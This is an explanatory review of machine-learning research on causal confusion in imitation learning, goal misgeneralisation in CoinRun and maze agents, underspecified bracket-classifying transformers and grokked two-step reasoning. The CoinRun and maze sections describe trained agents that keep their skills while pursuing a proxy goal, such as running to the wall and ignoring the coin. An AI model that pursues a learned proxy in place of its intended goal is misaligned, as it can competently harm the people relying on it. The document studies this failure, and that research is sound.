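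Recent positions show what the driver has just been doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. Ordinary overfitting would not explain the result, because the network with more information also had lower error on held-out recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a widespread special case, the "copycat problem", in which the misleading correlate is always the previous action.

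### Finding the causes by acting

If someone could switch the brake light on while the road was clear, the expert would not brake, and the confusion would be over. De Haan and colleagues' remedy is based on this idea. They assume that some unknown subset of the n observed variables causes the expert's actions, which leaves 2ⁿ possible subsets. They write each subset as a list G of ones and zeros and train a single network on randomly chosen subsets:

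π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

Here X ⊙ G sets every variable outside the subset to zero. The network also receives G, which identifies the remaining variables, so a single network represents a policy for each hypothesis about the causes.

The researchers can then compare all these policies by letting them act. In the first version, they run a policy for an episode, record its total reward, and use linear regression to estimate how much each variable contributes. They choose later subsets in proportion to exp(⟨w, G⟩), where w contains the estimated contributions, so useful variables appear more and more often. The regression treats contributions as additive, which keeps the search manageable even in Pong, where the 30 variables left after image compression have more than a billion subsets. In the second version, the researchers find the situations in which the policies disagree most and ask the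 expert what to do there.

On the two simplest tasks, the first version selected the right variables and, after tens of episodes, performed nearly as well as a network without the misleading input. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number. The version that asks the expert also worked on the simple tasks, but not on the Atari games. On the simple tasks, it needed far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the learner has reached.

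The method requires inputs that separate causes from correlates. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the variables of one task together by a random rotation, the reward after a fixed number of questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165. They also planted the misleading variable in every task themselves, and they describe their tests as simple and synthetic. Besides the recordings, the method needs either reward from the environment or an expert who can answer questions. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduced this requirement to the ability to choose the system's starting state. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes a true cause.

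### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of demonstrations, and the agent experiences the results of its own actions throughout training. Errors like the brake-light problem can still occur, because the agent can confuse the source of its reward with something that always accompanies it.

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character runs past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a test of whether agents can handle new levels, with the coin always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. Then they moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still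 dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that keeps its skills while pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. The agent missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored the coin would have, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

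When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, the agents pursued it far more reliably at test, and more randomisation helped further. These few levels had a large effect because the coin predicts the reward perfectly in every level, while running right fails whenever the coin is elsewhere. Colored MNIST was harder in this respect because colour predicted the label better than shape did.

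The random coins don't need to cover every position either. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent pursued the coin after it continued to learn on the altered levels without any reward there.

### Which correlate the agent follows

Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't following it, but several other rules would send the agent to the end of the level. It might be running right or heading for the wall where the coin used to stand. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two possibilities by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running.

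The agent's training algorithm also used a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and dropped once the agent had passed through it. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on the estimates. So the part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had learned different correlates of the same reward. Neither was trained on the far side of a wall, and they extrapolated to it differently.

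Agents pursued other correlates in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training gave no evidence about whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice reveals a tendency of the network and its training algorithm. In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for the chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When keys were twice as common as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key.

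Words like "goal" and "pursue" need a definition if they are to mean more than that the behaviour looks purposeful. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

p_agt averages over goal-directed policies, one for each possible reward R, and p_dev averages over fixed rules d that map observations to actions without any goal. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent's reward after the shift is low and p_agt is on average higher than p_dev. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed under this definition, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. But Langosco and colleagues wrote these paths by hand to represent each kind of failure. They acknowledge that the calculation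 quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it does not establish whether the CoinRun agent had a goal in this sense.

### Inside a maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was later placed elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks to find out what it had learned. The network had 3.5 million parameters and was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

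Mini and colleagues first examined the network's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it could not have been following location alone. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Straight-line distance to the cheese affected the outcome even after they accounted for path length. Only path length would matter for an agent planning the shortest route, so the network seems to have responded to cheese that looked close.

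The activations about halfway through the network form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They tested the 11 channels with interchange interventions, replacing their values in one maze with their values from another, and checked whether the network's most likely move changed at the point where the routes diverged. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the choice mainly through the location of the cheese, although the changes when the location was the same suggest that they also carried other information.

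The researchers could also steer the network by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, which often sent it towards the corresponding part of the maze. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the network's probabilities of making each correct move along the direct path to a target. In small mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-move probabilities, not success rates. At 0.695 per move, the chance of making ten correct moves in a row is under 3%, though the network could still reach the target after a detour. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

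Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but the evidence fits equally well if the channels only record where the cheese is and later layers turn this into movement. Editing the channels would then act like a false sighting of cheese, without changing the network's goal. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, which made it much less likely to head for the cheese, and found that this was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network. Adding the same difference had no effect, though it should have made the network head for the cheese more often if it strengthened a desire for cheese.

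The study shows that the network responded to both the cheese and the corner, and that the layout of the maze affected which one prevailed. "The agent learned to go to the corner" is therefore too simple a summary. Researchers already knew about the failure when the study began, so it doesn't show that someone could have predicted the failure from the network's internals.

### Choosing levels by regret

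More recent work tries to prevent goal misgeneralisation by changing what training optimises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximising average reward with minimising the worst expected regret. Suppose the coin in CoinRun is away from the wall in one level out of 10,000. An agent that always misses it there loses only 0.001 of its average reward of 10, so training can easily fail to correct the mistake, but the agent's regret in that level is the full 10. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret.

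In experiments with small grid worlds, ordinary training on randomised levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Methods that choose training levels by estimated regret were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. These methods also depend on whether the designers can generate levels that separate the intended goal from its correlates. If every level the generator could produce had its coin at the right-hand wall, an agent that always ran right would have no regret on any of them.

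Another possible intervention applies to agents that plan by proposing targets for themselves. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that a component that rejects unreachable targets would also reduce goal misgeneralisation. This should help with impossible targets, but the end of a CoinRun level is reachable, so the component would probably not reject it.

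### Whether scale removes the confusion

Today's large models learn mostly from huge fixed datasets, by predicting the next word or action. Some AI safety researchers argue that this can leave a model causally confused however much data it has. An unobserved cause can make the relation between two recorded variables differ from place to place, as the weather did in the ice cream example. A model trained on pooled data from many places learns an average over them, and adding data from the place where people will use it only shifts that average. The model will be wrong there unless the place happens to match the average, or the data reveal the missing cause or at least where each record comes from.

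The second part of the argument is that developers train a model to predict and then let it act, so its own outputs become part of its later inputs, as with the brake light. Further training after deployment might correct the errors, or it might teach the model new correlations that fail after the next shift.

One reply is that a large network can often infer variables that nobody recorded. A text that mentions shorts may also mention sunscreen or July. Language models' training data also contains many causal explanations, which a model can learn without running experiments.

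A more general reply is that a network that predicts well has in effect compressed its data into a short description. Spurious correlations compress the data poorly because each holds in only some of it, so as networks improve, they should discard these correlations and keep the true structure, which holds everywhere.

This is right under some conditions. Suppose X causes Y by the same rule in 100 towns, and only the frequency of X varies. Describing the data in the causal direction takes one number per town for the frequency of X and two shared numbers for the rule, or 102 in total. Describing them in the other direction takes three numbers per town, or 300, because the frequency of Y varies, and so does the frequency of X both when Y is present and when it is absent. With data from only one town, both directions take three numbers. Compression also could not distinguish the two worlds in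 the betting example, because their records were identical. The reply therefore depends on training data that cover many environments, with few mechanisms changing between them, and on a network that can tell the environments apart.

### Behaviour cloning at scale

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. The authors all work at the company Player2 and are describing their own model, though they have released its data, code and weights. The model plays 3D video games from the screen image, acting 20 times a second, and learned from more than 8,300 hours of human play. It also receives the previous actions as input, so it could do well in training by copying them.

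They first trained small networks on a version of the brake-light problem. The input said whether an obstacle was present and whether the brake light was on, along with three random numbers. They measured

c = log P(brake | obstacle, no light) − log P(brake | light, no obstacle),

which is zero for a network that responds equally to both and grows as it relies more on the obstacle. Networks with more layers learned the right rule faster. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, even though it could have represented the rule. This is surprising, because with the usual training loss such a network has no bad solutions to get stuck in, so the result may reflect the length of training or the learning rate.

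In this problem, the true cause is visible and predicts the action perfectly, so a network that keeps reducing its error must eventually find it. The problem doesn't test the argument against scale, which is about causes missing from the data.

For the large models, Yue and colleagues defined a causality score. They take a recorded sequence of images o and actions a, and replace each image with probability one half by an image from another scene in the same game, giving õ. The actions stay the same. The score adds up how much the model's predictions change:

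score(f) = Σ KL( f(o, a) ‖ f(õ, a) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ. The sum runs over ten points in each of 32 sequences. A model that only copied the previous action would score zero. If a model gave braking a probability of 0.9 with the real images and 0.5 with the altered ones, that point would add 0.37.

They trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to 500 million frames. The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. This is good evidence that the larger models relied more on the images, but it doesn't show that they relied on the right things in them. The driver in the original thought experiment reads the brake light from an image, so altering the images would change its predictions. It would therefore get a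 high score despite having the confusion that the score is supposed to detect.

The score also kept rising after models began to overfit, so a higher score can accompany worse predictions. Yue and colleagues therefore recommend reading it together with the test error. The comparison also doesn't isolate depth, the factor that mattered in the small problem, because the model with 600 million parameters has 9 layers and the one with 300 million has 20.

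In live play, the differences between models were modest. The largest took 36.8 seconds on average to complete a lap in a hovercraft game, compared with 41.1 for the smallest, whose times varied by about 9 seconds. Yue and colleagues also had to deal with distribution shifts unrelated to copying. Early versions scored well on recordings but played badly, partly because the training images had gone through video compression and a slightly different resizing program. The difference in resizing was invisible to people but changed the model's outputs.

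The training data were also not purely offline. When an earlier version of the model got stuck in a game, a person took over and steered it out, and the company added these corrections to the dataset. The corrections show the right action in situations that the model's own mistakes created, which recordings of good players lack. They make up less than 1% of the data but could still matter, since changing 2% of the levels in CoinRun was enough to alter what the agent pursued.

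## Bracket classifiers and the attention patterns that predict their rule

In CoinRun's training levels, running to the far right and fetching the coin earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either behaviour. When training data fit more than one rule like this, two training runs of the same program can learn different rules, and their scores on ordinary test data won't show the difference. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on data of this kind to test whether a model's attention on familiar inputs would predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. It often did, even though some of the attention patterns associated with a rule seemed to make the model worse at applying it.

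### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where a spurious feature makes a model more accurate in training, as colour did in Colored MNIST. Their examples of such cases include a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model for the training data had to use it. In an underspecified problem, a model with the right rule would score as well as any other, but training does not favour it over the others.

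Researchers can tell these situations apart by retraining the model with different random seeds. If the spurious feature helps in training, the new models should all fail on shifted data in much the same way. If the problem is underspecified, their scores on that data will vary. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

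In the best-known example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions, and on average two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions.

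The copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on questions such as whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would give 50%. A model that answers yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second gets all of these questions wrong.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many equally good solutions, and that small random differences decide which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that fits this account. Researchers grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low error connected their weights, and got essentially the same two groups as when they sorted them by accuracy on the difficult questions.

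### Counting and nesting

The models of Li and colleagues read a string of 2 to 40 brackets and answer True or False. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j, and let the depth at position j be

d(j) = o(j) − c(j).

Under the counting rule, a string of length n is True if d(n) = 0, meaning it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires d(j) ≥ 0 at every position j, so the closing brackets up to that position can't outnumber the opening ones.

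The string ")(" has one bracket of each kind, so the counting rule gives True. Its depth sequence is −1, 0, which starts below zero, so the nesting rule gives False. The string "()" has depths 1, 0 and is True under both rules.

| String | Depth sequence | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
|(()) | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training |
| ((() | 1, 2, 3, 2 | False | False | Training |
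| ))() | −1, −2, −1, −2 | False | False | Training |
| )( | −1, 0 | True | False | Shifted test |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | Shifted test |

Half the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a model can classify them all correctly with either rule. The shifted test set consists of 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. The shift comes from selecting the sample, as with the surveyor's file of shorts and ice cream sales. Only one in 11 strings with ten opening and ten closing brackets is properly nested, so the training data leave out most of the strings with equal counts.

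Li and colleagues score the shifted test by the nesting rule, so a model that always counts gets 0% and one that always checks the nesting gets 100%.

The researchers varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay (three settings), which pulls weights toward zero during training. They trained each of the 18 combinations with five sets of starting weights and three data orders, for 270 models in all. The largest models have about 153,000 parameters. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the training type.

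### Three kinds of behaviour

Li and colleagues plotted the models by their answers to the shifted test and saw three clusters. The models in one cluster followed the counting rule, those in another leaned towards the nesting rule, and those in a small third cluster answered True if the first bracket was an opening one and False otherwise.

| Layers (90 models each) | Exactly follow the counting rule | Follow the first bracket | Agree with the nesting rule at least 90% of the time |
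|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Li and colleagues take the clusters as support for the idea that models either follow a rule or don't, rather than following it to some degree, but the counts suggest the split is less clean. Most of the two-layer and three-layer models fall outside all three columns, and only three models in the whole population followed the nesting rule on every test string. On another of their measures, only 53% of the models had settled at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, by the end of training.

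The first-bracket rule scores about 55% on the shifted test, since about 55% of those strings begin with a closing bracket. On training strings it would score 75%, because it gets all the True strings right but only half the False ones. The models in this cluster scored at least 99% on the training strings, so they must have been doing something else.

Li and colleagues suggest that these models retain a "vestigial circuit", a mechanism from early in training that the models later learned to suppress on strings like those in the training data but not on others. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had the same 55% score at an earlier stage of training. Weight decay tends to remove mechanisms that are no longer needed in training, and all 18 first-bracket models had also trained without it.

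A single rule would also explain this behaviour. A model might answer True when the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. It would get every training string right, because every properly nested string starts with an opening bracket. The shifted strings all have equal counts, so its answers on them would depend only on the first bracket. The model would seem to change its rule under the shift while applying the same one throughout. Weight decay could remove the first-bracket check here too, because counting alone is enough for the training data.

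With weight decay, all the one-layer models learned to count. Weight decay also pushed three-layer models towards counting, but it pushed two-layer models towards nesting. This complicates the common idea that weight decay favours the simpler rule, because which rule is simpler seems to depend on the network. The number of attention heads made no significant difference. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order could move a model's score on the out-of-distribution test by more than 90 percentage points.

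### Heads that track depth

Each model gives its answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined each head's attention from this marker to each bracket. A head tracks depth on a string if some threshold separates its attention to positions of negative depth from its attention to all other positions. They call a head hierarchical if it tracks depth on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

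Nearly all the hierarchical heads are one of two types. A negative-depth head (called "violation-detecting" in the revised paper) attends more to positions of negative depth. A sign-matching head does the same when the string ends at a negative depth, but otherwise attends more to positions of zero or positive depth.

For example, the string "())(((" has depths 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2. A negative-depth head would attend most to the third bracket, while a sign-matching head would attend most to all the others. The string "()))" has depths 1, 0, −1, −2, and both heads would attend most to the last two brackets. Every string in the shifted test ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head that kept the same pattern would always attend most to the positions that do not break the nesting rule.

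Li and colleagues found no hierarchical heads in the first layer of any model. This is because attention in the first layer depends only on each bracket's own type and position, which don't determine its depth. A head can attend by depth only if an earlier layer has combined information from the preceding brackets.

### Predicting a model's rule

Li and colleagues tested the heads as predictors on the 180 models with two or three layers. They predicted that a model would lean towards nesting, meaning that it would score above 50% on the shifted test, if it had a hierarchical head on training-type strings. About half the models had such a head. Of those, 96% leaned towards nesting, and they made up 68% of all the models that did.

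These figures imply that nearly half the models without a hierarchical head also leaned towards nesting. Predicting nesting for every model would have been right about 71% of the time, compared with about 75% for the rule based on heads. A hierarchical head is therefore strong evidence of nesting, but not finding one is only weak evidence of counting.

The training settings might have been enough to predict this. Li and colleagues compared predictors by the chance that each would rank a random model from the nesting cluster above a random model from outside it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One predictor combined five general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, none of which involves depth.

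| Predictor | Random split of all 270 models | Models from one unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings predict best in the random split. They were bound to predict poorly in the last column, because all the models compared there have the same depth and weight decay, and the number of heads has little effect. The comparison is still useful because it shows that attention can help distinguish models when their settings do not. Hierarchical heads also predict less well in that column than in the random split, which includes one-layer models. Those models are an easy case because they have no hierarchical heads and never learn nesting.

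The group repeated the test on 79 language models that turn statements into questions and differ essentially only in their random seeds. On the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main one. The two rules give different questions for sentences such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the right question begins with "Does" and the wrong one with "Doesn't". In 59 models, at least one early head attended strongly to the main auxiliary on training-type sentences, and 76% of these models leaned towards the right rule. The reported figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 models leaned that way, so the presence of such a head helps predict a model's rule, but less than in the bracket task.

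### Flattening the attention

A natural explanation is that the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head in a bracket model attend equally to all earlier positions and left the rest of the network unchanged.

A network can still check nesting after this change. Suppose it represents an opening bracket as +1 and a closing one as −1. If the first layer attends equally to every bracket so far, it computes their average at each position. For "())(" these averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, which have the same signs as the depths. The network can then replace the positive values with zero, and the second layer can average the results at the last position. If that average isn't zero, the string breaks the nesting rule.

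In models with negative-depth heads, flattening the attention lowered accuracy on the shifted test, as expected if these heads helped to apply the nesting rule. In models with sign-matching heads, it raised accuracy, even though these heads were about as strongly associated with nesting as negative-depth heads were. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be by-products of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on shifted strings.

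On training-type strings, flattening reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average (0.5% in the first version of the paper). Across models, the effects on the two kinds of string correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues propose that the models contain backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

This result can be explained without backup circuits. A model that loses its ability to check nesting but can still count will get every training-type string right, because both rules give the same answer on those strings. Accuracy on them cannot reveal the loss, so there is little reason to expect it to track the change on the shifted strings. Li and colleagues are still right that an ablation with no effect in distribution is weak evidence that the ablated part does nothing.

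### How far the surprise goes

The pattern that predicts nesting and the pattern that hinders it are less closely connected than they first appear. For prediction, Li and colleagues classified heads by their attention on training-type strings. Flattening improved accuracy when they instead classified heads by their attention on the shifted strings. With the classification from training-type strings, flattening tended to lower accuracy on the shifted test for both types of head. So the heads that can give advance warning mostly seem to support the rule. Identifying the heads that hinder it would require the shifted strings, and anyone who had those could simply observe the model's answers.

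The classifications differ because heads change their behaviour under the shift. About a quarter of the sign-matching heads became negative-depth heads on the shifted strings, and 23% of all hierarchical heads stopped being hierarchical. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues counted 15 models with negative-depth heads on training-type strings and 31 on shifted strings, so at least 16 of the 31 gained these heads under the shift.

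Descriptions of a network's parts can therefore be underspecified too. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data include no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that responds to these male doctors might represent "doctor" or "male", and we can't tell which from the training data. Similarly, a head that matches signs on every string of the training type may be following another pattern that differs from sign matching only on the shifted strings.

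Flattening every head at once also makes it hard to tell which heads are responsible for the change in accuracy. It might come from some other head that tends to occur in the same models. Li and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in the first version of the paper and reported that flattening one head at a time had the same kind of effect, but weaker. In the revised paper, they report the same pattern after replacing each head's attention with its average. The single-head results show only the head with the largest effect in each model, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its typical size.

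Every correct answer on the shifted test is False, so anything that makes a model answer False more often raises its score. A general bias towards False can't explain why models with negative-depth heads got worse, but it could explain some of the improvement in the others. In the question-forming models, ablating the heads that predicted the rule changed accuracy on shifted sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such a case can exist, not as a general result.

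### Prediction without a mechanism

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) first presented the experiment in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, where they challenged the idea that only causal interventions can explain a model's behaviour. Some researchers define their field partly by that idea. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning that they refer to real things in the network.

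Li and colleagues instead defend instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations, whether or not the things it mentions exist. On this view, "this network has learned hierarchy" is a good hypothesis if it predicts what the network will do. They point out that geneticists learn a lot from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers, and that interventions can mislead. Editing a gene can activate a protein that suppresses tumours, so the cells that survive may be those in which it was already defective.

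A common cause could also explain the result, as in the ice cream example, where sunshine led people both to wear shorts and to buy ice cream. In the bracket experiment, the common cause would be the training run. Starting weights, data order and settings that lead a network to represent depth could produce both the nesting rule and heads that track depth, even if the rule doesn't use those heads. The two findings can both be true because flattening the attention changes one trained network, whereas the prediction relies on a correlation across many training runs.

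Joshi and colleagues hold that observations of a network's internals establish only associations. The prediction needs only an association across a population of models. But shorts predict purchases less well in a town with different weather, and hierarchical heads might predict nesting less well in networks trained differently. Whether the association holds in those networks depends on what produces it, which is a causal question.

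The method also needs information that is hard to get for large models. Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules before they looked for heads that tracked depth. Researchers can use the five attention statistics without knowing the rules, but they must first fit the predictor to many models whose behaviour on shifted inputs is already known. Training all the bracket models and some recurrent networks for comparison took about 25 hours on a modern AI chip, but training hundreds of copies of a leading language model would be impractical. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to matter less in larger networks.

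Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. This is a harder test than the bracket experiment in one respect, because the agents had to predict specific changes in behaviour rather than choose between two known rules. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* reports more success predicting whether a language model's answers will be correct, and finds that the most robust predictors are features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour.

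## Two-step reasoning and the circuit that limits it

Li and colleagues could often predict a bracket model's rule from its attention, but did not establish how the model applied it. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) traces a computation through a network and uses the computation's layout to explain which questions the network can answer. The transformers in the study learned to combine pairs of facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", but could not combine facts that had appeared in training only on their own. The same kind of network could compare two people's ages using such facts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the network stores its facts.

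### Composing and comparing

For the first task, they invented a world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. The rule for composing two facts is

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t).

In the example, h is Barack, r₁ is "wife", b is Michelle, r₂ is "born in" and t is 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but does not appear in the question. The network receives h, r₁ and r₂ and has to produce t in a single pass, without writing down b.

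Wang and colleagues trained the network on all 40,000 single facts, but they reserved a random 5% and built two-step training examples only from the rest. In one run they used 7.2 such examples per unreserved fact, or about 274,000. The in-distribution test asks new two-step questions about unreserved facts. The out-of-distribution test asks two-step questions about reserved facts, all of which the network can recall individually. Both tests apply the same rule to facts the network saw in training, so they differ only in which facts the questions combine.

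The eight-layer network fitted more than 99% of its training data within about 14,000 steps, but until then it had scored at most 9.2% on the in-distribution test. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after about 50 times as many steps the score was close to 100%. Researchers call it grokking when a network generalises long after fitting its training data. The network's accuracy on the reserved facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

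A shortage of examples does not explain the network's score of zero on the reserved facts. With 18 two-step examples per fact, about 95% of all possible ones, it reached 96.7% on the in-distribution test before it had finished fitting the training data, but still failed on those facts. Larger networks and larger worlds gave the same pattern.

In the comparison task, 1,000 entities each had 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute had 20 possible values. The network learned every entity's values as individual facts and had to answer, for example, whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. Wang and colleagues reserved 10% of these facts and used none of them in the training comparisons. The network again needed grokking to generalise, but this time it also generalised to comparisons that used the reserved facts.

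### Locating the two steps

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the composition network computed in its intermediate layers. The lens applies the network's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, showing which token the network would predict from it. After five of the eight layers, the activation at the first relation ("wife") strongly predicted the bridge entity (Michelle). Once the network had grokked, the activation at the second relation predicted that relation itself.

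They then used interchange interventions to measure which activations affected the answer. They paired each question with a version in which one token was replaced so that the answer changed, and swapped activations between the two. The causal strength of an activation is the share of questions on which swapping it alone changes the answer. The causal strength of the activation that held the bridge entity was very low at the start of grokking and then rose sharply. After grokking, changing h or r₁ had no effect on the fifth-layer activation at the second relation, so the network had not begun to combine the second relation with the first fact by that layer.

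These results give a circuit with two stages. The first five layers look up Barack's wife, and the last three use Michelle and "born in" to look up 1964. Wang and colleagues counted any change in the answer, regardless of what it changed to. The evidence would be stronger if they had inserted another bridge entity and checked that the network gave that person's year of birth.

Before grokking, the network was probably recalling most of the training answers directly. The bridge entity was already readable but had little effect on the answer, so someone relying on the readout alone might have concluded that the network was reasoning in two steps.

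Wang and colleagues explain the switch by the number of facts each method has to store. A network that memorises everything must store the 40,000 single facts and the 274,000 two-step answers. The two-stage circuit stores each single fact at most twice, so it needs no more than 80,000. Weight decay favours the method that stores less, and stronger weight decay did make grokking faster. Adding more two-step examples per single fact widens the gap in storage between the two methods, which fits the finding that the network generalises faster when that ratio is higher.

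### Why the reserved facts fail

The circuit needs a second copy of each fact because an ordinary transformer has separate weights in every layer. By the time the network looks up Michelle's year of birth in the second stage, the computation has already passed the early layers, so the later layers must store the fact too. Training includes a question about every fact on its own, but the early layers can answer those questions. A second copy therefore reduces the training error only for facts that served as the second step of some training example, and not for the reserved facts.

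This explanation implies that a question about reserved facts should fail only in the second stage. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the network still had the right bridge entity and second relation after the fifth layer.

In the comparison task, the question names both entities, so the network can look up their ages at the same time. The circuit Wang and colleagues found does this in the first five layers, and its later layers only compare the two values. The network therefore needs only one copy of each fact. The early layers have to store the reserved values to answer questions about single facts, so those values are available for comparisons too.

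The explanation also implies that reserving only the first of two facts should lower accuracy much less than reserving only the second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the cases separately in a world of the same size. Accuracy rose late in training when only the first fact was reserved, but stayed near chance whenever the second was reserved.

The researchers also investigated why the improvement came late. They took the activation for a bridge entity in a two-step question and replaced it with the activation for the same entity from a different single fact. Early in training, this usually made the network answer incorrectly. It began to answer correctly after replacements from unreserved facts as its in-distribution score rose, and after replacements from reserved facts later, as it learned to answer questions with a reserved first fact.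 So the network first had to represent a bridge entity such as Michelle in the same way whichever fact led to her.

In the most direct test of the missing copy, Zhang and colleagues continued training a trained network but updated only the fifth layer and those above it. They trained it on the reserved facts, supplied as pairs of activations for the entity and the relation, without any two-step questions. Accuracy on questions with a reserved second fact improved substantially.

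### Sharing weights between layers

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the network's design. They gave the first four layers and the last four the same weights, so whatever the early layers learned was in the later ones too. With 12.6 two-step examples per fact, this network did learn to answer questions about reserved facts, although much later than questions about unreserved ones.

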